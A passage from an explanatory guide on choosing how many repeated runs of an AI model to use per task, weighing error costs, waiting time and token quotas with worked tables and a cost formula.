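The filter's saving of 29% to 37% is partly due to comparing it with a vote of 64 runs. Always taking 32 runs saves half and loses at most one percentage point. Bahuguna did not compare the filter with a fixed vote of about 40 or 46 runs, which would be a fair test. With agents, Sethi sampled more actions only when the first ones disagreed. This used 45% fewer calls than always voting among four actions and won slightly more games.

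Another option is to repeat only some of the tasks. Suppose that two runs disagree on 40 of the 200 tasks in the earlier example, and that 20 tasks would be especially costly to get wrong:

| Plan | Runs | Time at 2 million tokens a minute |
|---|---|---|
| One run per task | 200 | 2.5 hours |
| Ten runs for the 20 costliest tasks, one for the rest | 380 | 4.75 hours |
| Two runs per task, then eight more where they disagree | 720 | 9 hours |
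| Ten runs per task | 2,000 | 25 hours |

Repeating a task only when its first two runs disagree saves 64% of the runs, but it misses every error those two runs share. Choosing tasks by cost avoids that problem for the costly tasks, which get all ten runs even when the first two agree, but it leaves the other 180 tasks unchecked.

### Choosing the number of runs

The right number depends on what an error costs, how long the user can wait and how much quota is available.

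Running a random sample of tasks with known answers several times each gives an estimate of errors, token use and time. A small sample often underestimates the cost because a few tasks are much longer than the rest. In Bahuguna's data, a projection from 8 problems had to be raised by 23% to cover the true cost 95% of the time, and one from 32 problems by 10%.

**2. Weigh errors against runs.** If a run costs $c$, an error costs $L$, and the error rate with $n$ runs is $e(n)$, choose the $n$ with the lowest value of

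$$nc + L\,e(n)$$

Here is an invented example in which a run costs $2:

| Runs | Error rate | Total if an error costs $100 | Total if an error costs $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | $22 | $202 |
| 3 | 17% | $23 | $176 |
| 5 | 16% | $26 | $170 |
| 10 | 15.5% | $35.50 | $175 |

One run is best when an error costs $100, and five runs are best when it costs $1,000. If the system passes disputed cases to a person, the total should also include the cost of that person's time.

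The slow runs in the sample are a better guide to delay than the average. If run times are exponentially distributed with a mean of four minutes, a user who can wait 20 minutes can start up to seven runs in parallel and have at least a 95% chance that all of them finish in time.

**4. Check the quota.** The largest number of runs per task is

$$\frac{\text{tokens allowed per minute} \times \text{minutes available}}{\text{number of tasks} \times \text{tokens counted per run}}$$

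In eight hours, the rate limit in the example allows 960 million tokens. Running all 200 tasks once uses 300 million, so each task can have three runs (960 ÷ 300 = 3.2), or fewer if retries and grading use too much of the allowance.

**5. The smallest of the three numbers sets the runs per task, unless the runs are spread unevenly.** If an error costs $1,000, the steps above give five, seven and three, so the quota limits each task to three runs. The quota allows 640 runs in eight hours. Running every task twice uses 400 of them. If the two runs disagree on 40 tasks, the remaining 240 are enough to run each of those tasks six more times.
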